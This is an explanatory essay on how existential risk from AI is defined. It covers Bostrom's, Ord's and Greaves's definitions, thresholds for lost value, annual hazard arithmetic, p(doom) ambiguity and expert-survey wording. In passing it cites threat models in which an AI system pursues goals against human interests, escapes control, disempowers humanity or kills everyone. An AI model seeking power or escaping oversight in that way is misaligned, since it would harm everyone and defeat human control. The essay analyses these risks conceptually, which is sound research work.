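# How existential risk from AI is defined, and what loose definitions do to research and accountability

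## What a claim of existential risk has to specify

"AI poses an existential risk" usually means that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and AI researchers, company executives, journalists and legislators have since adopted it, often without defining it. Nobody can judge the claim true or false as it stands, because it doesn't specify what would have to happen, or by when. Two people who expect the same future could therefore disagree about the claim, if one accepts it because they expect machines to take over most important decisions this century and the other rejects it because they doubt that any technology could kill literally everyone.

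### Six missing details

A claim of existential risk from AI has to specify the outcome, how severe it must be to count, the time window, the condition under which the claim holds, the causal role of AI, and who could judge that the outcome had occurred.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps numerous and rich, but with no real influence over the direction of civilisation and no way to regain that influence.

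The severity threshold is the amount of harm or lost value at which an outcome starts to count as existential. For extinction, the threshold is zero survivors, but for disempowerment, someone has to choose how much influence people must lose. Sienicki and Sienicki put human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they offer the scale as shorthand and don't calibrate it or set a cut-off.

Much of the confusion around "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI leads to disaster, comes from unstated time windows and conditions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things the number might mean, including the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the human range of abilities), or soon after superintelligence, which would far exceed that range. Suppose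 someone puts the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction soon after its arrival at 50 per cent. They might give their p(doom) as 50 per cent, which is conditional on superintelligence arriving, or as 10 per cent, which is the unconditional probability of extinction by that route. A reader commenting on King's essay noted that people also seldom state how they assume humanity will respond to the danger. The probability could be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts.

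A claim of existential risk from AI has to specify what role AI plays in causing the disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two main routes to extinction discussed in the literature. In the first, people cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for instance by using a model to help design a pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and escapes control. Someone who counts only the second route will give a lower estimate of the risk than someone who counts both. Anyone who includes the first route also has to decide how much the model must have contributed for the disaster to count.

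There may also be nobody able to judge whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Extinction would leave no witnesses, and people who survived disempowerment would struggle to show that it was permanent because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never come. Survivors might also not mind what had happened. The research group Convergence Analysis cites the philosopher Toby Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", such as a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion. Survivors might not even notice, as in a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also cited by Convergence Analysis, in which AI goes badly wrong and there may be no moment when people generally recognise it.

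### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, though Bostrom and Ord word the definition slightly differently. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Writers often use one term when they mean the other. Convergence Analysis quotes a biosecurity paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that gives certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this would mean that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any risk of extinction. Critics of the paper found that reading implausible, because any global pandemic surely carries some risk. Similarly, if any probability above zero counts as an existential risk, almost nobody could deny that AI poses one, and the claim would be uninformative.

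Extinction risk is narrower because it covers only the death of all humans. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and proponents switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme". Their examples include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of such risks, and the AI executive Aidan Gomez, who criticises the attention they get. Because the AI debate is mostly about extinction, Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. Convergence Analysis instead recommends using "extinction" for that outcome and keeping "existential risk" for the broader idea. That seems better, because "extinction" is already a plain word and the Swoboda proposal would leave no term that covers permanent disempowerment.

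Narrowing the term does little harm when the author states the narrower meaning. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) models every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly to keep the models simple, and invites readers to apply the results only to extinction risk.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might recover. Writers disagree mostly about how severe the harm must be. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, quoted in the essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, exclude a disaster with 10,000 deaths, include one with 10 million, and leave the range between them open. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, with severe disruption of the global order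 as an alternative. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident. The highest of these figures, 10 million, is 200,000 times the lowest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of proposals to slow AI development, uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control and specifies no death toll.

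Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. This works for extinction, but on Bostrom and Ćirković's definition it can fail for disempowerment, because a society could lock in a bad future without a sharp rise in deaths or economic damage. Anyone who watches only for mass casualties would miss that case. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C), where E is an existential outcome and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. A forecaster can drop the last term only by assuming it is zero.

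### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified

In everyday speech people call almost any unclear statement ambiguous. Philosophers of language distinguish several faults, and three of them matter here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Global catastrophe" is vague in this sense as Bostrom and Ćirković define it. If an attacker used AI to make a pathogen and 300,000 people died, their definition would not settle whether this was a global catastrophe. More facts about the outbreak would not settle it either, so someone would have to choose a threshold.

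The word "doom" has several distinct meanings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* illustrated the problem with two invented speakers, Alice and Bob. Both think that humanity will very probably lose control of its future, and both are much less worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 per cent, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives 5 per cent, meaning death, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, but Bob puts disempowerment at 95 per cent and accepts it in exchange for the technology. They agree about the facts and disagree about whether such a future is acceptable, but their different figures make it look as if they disagree about the facts.

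An underspecified statement lacks a detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker who has sisters in three cities and announces a visit to one of them. The listener understands the statement but doesn't know which city the speaker will visit. "There is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction" is also underspecified, because the meaning of "extinction" is clear but the statement gives no date.

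These faults need different repairs. Alice and Bob need to define "doom", because they would still misunderstand each other about "doom by 2050". A forecast without a deadline needs a date, however well its terms are defined. The claim "AI poses an existential risk" needs both a definition and a date. It also needs a threshold, because on the broad meaning of "existential", humanity could lose a good deal of its potential and nobody could say whether the loss was large enough to count.

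### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, can find such gaps before anyone assigns a probability by using the clarity test, which SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) calls the clairvoyance test. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can correctly answer any question about the future but has no expertise or analytical skill. A question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without asking what you meant. In the textbook's example, a clairvoyant asked about a company's production costs in a future year would need to know whether you want today's dollars or that year's, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs.

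"Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" fails the clairvoyance test, while "Will any human being be alive on 1 January 2100?" passes, or very nearly does. The second question leaves out AI, and adding "because of AI" would require causal analysis, which the clairvoyant cannot do. For example, if a war over computer chips ended in an engineered plague, someone would have to judge whether that counted as a catastrophe caused by AI. The question would have to be about something a person could look up, such as whether an AI system designed the pathogen.

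Unlike any human judge, the clairvoyant also sees the whole future, so a question can be clear even if no person could check the answer. "Will humanity permanently lose control of its future?" could pass the test once someone had defined control, and still be impossible to settle in 2100.

Giving a probability does not make an unclear question clear. The textbook prefers numbers to words, and reports that in seminars with company executives, one person's "unlikely" could mean 20 to 30 per cent and another's less than 5. But it also warns that a probability for an ill-defined quantity is of dubious quality at best, and that the problem gets worse when an analyst compares answers from different people. Averaging Alice's 90 per cent and Bob's 5 gives 47.5 per cent, which is not the probability of any defined event.

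A fuller version of the opening sentence might be: "If a developer builds an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2040, there is a 10 per cent chance that no human will be alive at the end of 2060 and that the system's own uninstructed actions will be the direct cause." The numbers are invented, and the clairvoyant would still have trouble judging what counts as a "direct cause". But two people who disagreed about this claim would probably be disagreeing about the same thing, and anyone alive in 2061 would know that the extinction had not happened.

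### Annual hazard

The length of the window can change a probability a great deal. Gan defines the hazard rate as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The annual hazard is the same quantity per year. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h. If h never changes, the chance of getting through n years is that figure multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − h)^n, and the risk over the whole period is

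1 − (1 − h)^n

If the annual hazard were a constant 1 per cent, the risk would be 9.6 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.99^10), 26 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 100 years. Someone who believed this could honestly report any of the three figures. Similarly, a "20 per cent risk" implies an annual hazard of about 2.2 per cent if it covers a decade, but only about 0.22 per cent if it covers a century.

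This matters for rules as well as for conversation. Gan reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example at 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent. Three such companies would together run a risk of about 30 per cent over the year, if their risks were independent.

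Very long windows mislead in the opposite direction, by making a large cut in risk look small. Bostrom calculated the enormous value of cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, in a scenario where humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad, who works with risk per century, points out that this cut is far from small. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six.

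Thorstad's calculation and the invented example above both use a constant hazard, which is a rather severe simplification for AI. In Gan's model, the hazard rises as systems become more capable and falls as safety research accumulates. Part of it, which Gan calls state hazard, builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use. The rest, step hazard, comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. A pause in development would stop the step hazard for as long as it lasted, but the state hazard would continue, so the risk cannot be calculated from elapsed time alone. The hazard may also be concentrated in a short period. Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed. Spread evenly over a century, the same 75 per cent would be an annual hazard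 of only about 1.4 per cent, and a government planning around that figure would badly misjudge how much time it had. Ord and others have suggested a longer version of this pattern, the "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now and soon drops to a permanently low level.

Uncertainty about h matters even if h is constant. Suppose the annual hazard is either zero or 2 per cent, with even odds. The average is 1 per cent, as in the example, but the risk over 100 years is 43 per cent instead of 63, because in half of the cases there is no danger. The formula also applies only to an event that happens in a particular year. A gradual loss of human control may have no such year, in which case a forecaster has to pick a measurable point of no return before an annual hazard can be defined.

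## The philosophical definition and its missing threshold

Most writers who define existential risk at all take their definition from Bostrom or Ord, and neither philosopher gives a figure for how much humanity would have to lose. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, has since written the definition as an inequality with that figure left open, and she thinks quite different figures would be reasonable. Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on which figure is used.

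### From Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if people could recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it would kill them or cripple them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The paper formally defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

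The definition sets no numerical threshold for "drastically", and Bostrom's examples show why setting one would be hard. One of the paper's four categories, "shrieks", covers futures in which humanity develops into something more advanced but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, and he leaves that problem open. Suppose a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today. Then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation would be a major existential risk if it came eighty years from now, because almost all of those people would be dead.

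In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The paper has four new classes, based on "technological maturity", which means having close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
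- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

"Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value comes about, as in a rich civilisation of machines without conscious experience. Bostrom doesn't say how small that part must be.

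"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would not go extinct if people evolved or engineered themselves into another species. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, even one that some moral theories would regard as fairly harmless. Extinction and stagnation could then be identified by description alone, but identifying flawed realisation and subsequent ruination still requires a value judgement.

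Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord then explains, in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, that the destruction can be complete or nearly complete, as when civilisation collapses and only a remote chance of recovery remains. "I leave the thresholds vague," Ord writes, and adds that after such an event "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

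The two halves of that last phrase don't quite match. If humanity lost 60 per cent of its potential, the greater part would be gone, but the remaining 40 per cent would not be "very little". Convergence Analysis prefers to say that an existential catastrophe destroys "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and puts smaller lasting losses in a separate category. That wording is closer to the second half of Ord's phrase but still vague.

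Ord's definition also covers losses that would not look like disasters. If humanity could achieve far more than it has today, permanently locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the choice may do lasting damage.

### Why "the extinction of the human species" fails

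Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is human extinction. This is wrong in at least two ways. First, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction at the last moment physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the definition needs the word "premature". Second, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad in itself if our descendants evolve into another species, or if other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for wellbeing take our place.

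"Intelligent and sentient life on Earth" doesn't work either. If people left a ruined Earth and did equally well on other planets, nothing of great value would be lost. But the end of life from Earth should still count even if an unrelated alien civilisation survived elsewhere. Greaves settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Extinction is a useful concept, but too narrow for Greaves's purpose. It omits a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. It also omits a permanent world dictatorship, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of human history. Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone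 dies.

### Value lost in fact and expected value lost

An event could be "as bad as extinction" because of what actually follows from it, or because of what people could reasonably expect to follow. Suppose an AI-assisted dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent, but collapses after thirty years. The takeover was not an existential catastrophe if we judge it by the value actually lost, but it may well have been one if we judge it by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

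Greaves finds it reasonable but a little awkward to define an existential catastrophe by how much value is actually lost. Nobody could be sure at the time of the takeover whether it was an existential catastrophe. The definition could also count events that seem harmless. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born later. If one of those people founds a permanent tyranny a century later, that help led to the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves doesn't think this rules out the definition, because nobody could have predicted the tyranny and the example wouldn't justify spending anything to stop people helping each other across roads. But it is one reason to base the definition on expected value instead, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015).

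Expected value depends on what the evaluator knows, which creates a problem that Greaves illustrates with a case called Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this until the public finds out.

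The discovery itself is an existential catastrophe under a definition that uses conditioning, the usual way to update on evidence. Suppose that before the discovery the public reasonably put the chance of a lock-in at 10 per cent, and that the future is worth 100 if the regime can fall and nothing if it can't. The expected value is then 90. Conditioning on the discovery raises the chance of a lock-in to nearly 100 per cent, so the expected value falls to nearly zero. Most people would say instead that the takeover was the catastrophe and that the discovery only revealed it.

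Greaves avoids this with an operation called counterfactual imaging, which philosophers also use in decision theory. She asks what the discovery would cause, not what it would be evidence for. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't lock anything in, so under imaging the chance of a lock-in stays at 10 per cent and the expected value stays at 90. In most of the imagined cases, the evidence would then be misleading. A locked-in takeover still removes nearly all the expected value, even if nobody ever learns of the lock-in, because imaging assumes only that the takeover happens, not that anyone knows about it.

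Greaves then considers whether "potential", the word that Bostrom and Ord use, could mean something better than expected value. Defining it as the value of the best future still possible fails because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave the best future possible, so by this definition humanity would have lost nothing. Defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could rules out too much, since many of the feared scenarios are bad precisely because humanity would not be acting well. Greaves concludes that expected value is the only workable meaning of "potential", and that using the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

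Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this condition, a catastrophe that ended within two centuries could count as existential. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this would be as bad as extinction. She excludes such cases because they are unrealistic and because the real worries all concern futures that stay bad.

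### The fraction α

Write V₀ for the expected value of the future before an event, V_C for the expected value if the event happens, and V_X for the expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. In simplified notation, Greaves's test is that the event is an existential catastrophe if

V₀ − V_C > α(V₀ − V_X)

The left side is the value the event would destroy. The bracket on the right is the value extinction would destroy, which Greaves treats as the whole value of humanity's future. The fraction α is the share of that value that must be lost for the event to count. Greaves says in a footnote that one might set α at 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

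Suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. An AI system takes over, leaving a 40 per cent chance that humanity fully recovers and a 60 per cent chance of a future worth no more than extinction. The expected value after the takeover is 40, so the expected loss is 60. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50 per cent, because the loss exceeds 50, but not if α is 90 per cent.

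In cases like this, α sets how unlikely recovery must be for a takeover to count. If α is 50 per cent, a takeover counts when the chance of recovery is below one half. If α is 90 per cent, it counts only when that chance is below one in ten. The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown counts at both values.

The choice of α also changes estimates of risk. A forecaster might put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent and the separate chance of a takeover of the kind just described at 10 per cent. These same beliefs give an existential risk of 12 per cent if α is 50 per cent, and 2 per cent if α is 90 per cent. A published p(doom) almost never comes with enough detail to tell which threshold the forecaster used.

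Even with α fixed, whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe would depend on how likely people had thought it was, because V₀ already includes that probability. The example set V₀ at 100, as if nobody had expected a takeover. If people had thought it 50 per cent likely, V₀ would have been 70, halfway between 100 and 40. The takeover would then reduce expected value by 30, which is less than half of 70, so it would no longer count even at α = 50 per cent. The cut-off in this example is a prior probability of one in three, so an optimist who had put the probability lower would have to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, while a pessimist who had put it higher would not.

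Greaves notices the extreme version of this, in which an event that was already almost certain hardly changes the expected value and so doesn't count. She also discusses a lock-in that happened in 2010 and is known to everyone by 2023. Judged by the evidence of 2023, it causes no further loss of expected value. One of her answers is to judge a past event by the evidence available before it happened. That works for a surprise event, but not for a takeover that people had expected for years. A simpler solution may be to compare the future after the takeover with the future in which no takeover happens, which gives a loss of 60 out of 100 however likely the takeover was. Extinction doesn't raise this problem, because the loss from immediate extinction is always the whole of V₀ − V_X.

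### Three scenarios under six definitions

The definitions disagree most clearly about unusual cases. In the table, the successors are conscious and flourishing, and the loss of control is permanent. The row for human extinction uses the narrower meaning that Swoboda and colleagues prefer. The last row uses the three endpoints of Sienicki and Sienicki: extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment.

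| Definition | All humans die, but flourishing AI successors remain | Humans live comfortably without control | A long dictatorship eventually falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction only (Swoboda and colleagues) | Yes, if "humanity" means the species | No | No |
| Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential (Bostrom) | No | Only if most of the possible value never comes about | No |
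| Destruction of longterm potential (Ord) | No | Only if very little potential remains | Yes, if its fall had been only a remote chance |
| Large loss of value in fact (Greaves) | No | Only if the loss exceeds α | No, unless it used up a large share of the future |
| Large loss of expected value (Greaves) | No, if people could expect the successors to flourish | Only if the expected loss exceeds α | Yes, if its fall had looked unlikely enough |
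| Any of three endpoints (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes, unless the assessor accepts the successors as continuing humanity's future | Yes, if the loss of influence is extensive enough | No |

The successors case is the hardest to accept. In it, every living person dies, but under four of the six definitions no existential catastrophe has happened. This follows from valuing intelligent, sentient life in general rather than one species. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's statement that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. Someone who tells a general audience that "AI poses an existential risk" almost certainly doesn't mean to leave open whether killing everyone would count.

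For the comfortable humans, the answer depends on what a person values as well as on α. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good life might value their world at 30 out of 100, a loss of 70, which counts at α = 50 per cent but not at 90. Someone who cares only about how pleasant people's lives are might value it at 95, and a loss of 5 doesn't count at either threshold.

On the expected-value definition, the dictatorship that later falls still counts as an existential catastrophe because of how the future looked when it took power. Greaves suggests describing such a case as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. This description requires judging permanence, too, by what people could expect at the time. If permanence depends on what happened later,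 the regime's fall would show that there had been no existential catastrophe.

### Is there a fact about what "potential" means?

Torres (2015) argues in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that no "facts of the matter" could settle a dispute about humanity's potential. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to transcend human biology, may measure progress by productivity, population and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist may think people will fulfil their potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. Others might prefer Bhutan's measure, gross national happiness. Torres sees the same problem with the term "intelligent life", and asks whether intelligent life would survive a volcanic winter that killed every human but spared the chimpanzees.

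In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that "intelligent" may mean able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself, which would probably exclude chimpanzees.

On the meaning of "potential", Bostrom concedes that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept, like democracy. We don't need a political theory to see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but other cases require judgement. Bostrom thinks some futures are similarly clear, such as one in which a few people scrape a living in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology lies unused. For unclear cases, he recommends treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. If an outcome might be bad and certainly wouldn't be good, we have a reason to avoid it. We also have a reason to keep humanity's options open until we better understand what is valuable.

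This is sensible advice about caution, but it is less useful for deciding which outcomes to count, because a forecaster who includes every outcome that *might* be existentially bad will include nearly any large and lasting change. Replacing "potential" with expected value doesn't remove the problem. Greaves's inequality requires a number for the value of each future, and the transhumanist might assign 1 to a permanent return to hunting and gathering while the anarcho-primitivist assigns 100. The numbers would let them state their disagreement exactly, which is useful, but Torres is right that no observation would settle it.

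Torres also objects to the word "permanent", because it excludes a civilisation that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers. A definition based on the value actually lost can include this case, since the wasted years are part of the loss.

Torres's most useful contribution is a pair of counterexamples. In "good extinction", humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* is gone but nothing has gone wrong. In "bad extinction", someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, kill everyone, then colonise the universe and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, on a transhumanist view, fulfilled its potential. Torres suggests defining an existential risk as one to our current population or to any future population "that we care about".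 This gives the answers most people would want in both cases, but it makes the definition depend on who "we" are.

### Whose values does the definition contain?

That dependence is Cremer and Kemp's main complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that the usual definitions contain the values of a small group, namely transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which seeks the greatest sum of wellbeing, including by adding happy people) and strong longtermism (which gives priority to effects on the distant future). Their best example is permanent stagnation. If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, Bostrom's classification would count this as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction by nuclear war.

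Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, though their evidence is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a wider group than total utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured public opinion on a billion years of stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on what people want from the far future.

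Cremer and Kemp find more abstract definitions worse in one respect, because readers can't see the values in them. Ord leaves "potential" open and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They accept as a partial answer that certain events, such as an asteroid strike, would remove good options on almost any view. But they think people would agree on few outcomes besides extinction.

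Bostrom argues that people need not be utilitarians to care about existential risk. They might feel loyalty to humanity as a shared project, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Adams, or feel that they owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support concern about extinction but not strong longtermism. They seem to be right at least about stagnation, because someone who wants to hand civilisation on to their grandchildren has no obvious reason to regard a fair, stable, low-technology world as a disaster.

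Greaves's version is open to a similar objection, because it uses the badness of extinction as its benchmark. On some views, no one loses anything if future people are never born. Others hold that humans do so much harm to animals that early extinction would be for the best. If extinction is no loss, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any expected loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different benchmark, but would probably still want a word for a permanent world tyranny.

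Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too ambiguous for a rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how severe the loss must be and how likely it must be to be permanent. Greaves replies to this kind of worry that a vague α is *desirable*, because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague or arbitrary in the same way. This is convincing as a point about concepts. Setting α at 73 per cent would misdescribe what people mean by "existential catastrophe", just as defining "tall" as at least 183 centimetres would misdescribe what they mean by that word.

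But two people assessing the same takeover need to use the same α, or their results can't be compared. They can agree on a value without claiming it is the true boundary, or give results for both 50 and 90 per cent. Greaves would presumably agree, since she mainly asks writers to make clear which definition they are using.

The two sides make similar recommendations for research practice. Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. Greaves suggests that scientists keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term and separately study, in less value-laden terms, the events most likely to fall under it, such as a lock-in involving AI. Under either proposal, scientists could describe the events they study without first agreeing on the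 value of the future.

### Two repairs

The proposal by Swoboda and colleagues to use "existential risk" primarily for extinction goes furthest in removing value judgements, because it needs no α and no estimate of what the future is worth. They know that Ord and other philosophers use the term more broadly, but they point to work such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, which describes AI disempowering humanity and eventually causing its extinction.

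The narrow term would leave out very little if AI systems that took control would nearly always kill everyone, but it would leave out a large part of what people fear if those systems might keep people alive indefinitely, or if humans might lose their influence gradually and without violence. It would not cover Secret Lock-in at all. Greaves's objections to defining catastrophe by the end of a species also apply. A time window solves the problem of extinction in the very distant future, but the author still has to say whether "humanity" includes successors.

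Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) keep the broad meaning and count any of three endpoints as an existential catastrophe. They describe a possible future by whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity remains and how much influence people have. They don't combine these into a single measure of severity, because a large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a disaster with an enormous death toll might be able to rebuild.

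The proposal differs most from Greaves's definition in how it handles the chance of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an endpoint as something that either happens or doesn't, and use probability to express uncertainty about which. A low chance of recovery therefore doesn't make a collapse irreversible. When the takeover with a 40 per cent chance of recovery begins, it is not yet settled whether it is a catastrophe. We can report that it carries a 60 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without choosing an α. The proposal shares a disadvantage that Greaves found in defining catastrophe by the value actually lost, which is that people living through the takeover could not know whether the endpoint had already arrived.

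Other parts of Sienicki and Sienicki's scheme still depend on thresholds. They propose no universal number for civilisational collapse. They count permanent disempowerment as existential only if humanity loses enough influence to curtail its future potential. This condition reuses Bostrom's phrase, so Torres's objection to it applies again. They acknowledge that someone must judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They also treat human extinction as existential because they assume that no successors would preserve humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who rejects this assumption would have to revise the classification.

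The endpoints can overlap, so a forecaster can't simply add their probabilities. Suppose someone puts extinction at 5 per cent and the permanent loss of human influence, which they take to include extinction, at 10 per cent. The chance of either is 10 per cent, not 15.

Separate endpoints seem more useful than the other repair, provided that extinction always gets its own figure. The forecaster who expected a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a takeover could report 2 per cent for extinction and 6 per cent for permanent disempowerment of the survivors, since 60 per cent of takeovers would never be reversed. Readers who follow Swoboda and colleagues could use the 2 per cent, while those who think permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction could add the two and get 8 per cent, which neither value of α gives.

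## Expert surveys and the wording of the question

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, which asked for a single probability covering both human extinction and disempowerment. People most often summarised the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, in one case in an illogical direction.

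### Three versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. Nearly all respondents answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about existential risk.

Every version began "What probability do you put on" and had the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version the cause was "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version went back to "future AI advances" and added "within the next 100 years". A preprint of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives these results:

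| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The general version covers any way that AI advances could ruin humanity, so it includes every case in the loss-of-control version, along with others, such as a war fought with AI weapons that stayed under human command. The loss-of-control outcome therefore can't be more probable than the general one, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

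Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The groups may have differed by chance, and the medians exaggerate the gap between them. Hardly anyone gave an answer between 5 and 10 per cent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of a group answers 10 or more. That share was 47 per cent in the general group and 51 per cent in the loss-of-control group.

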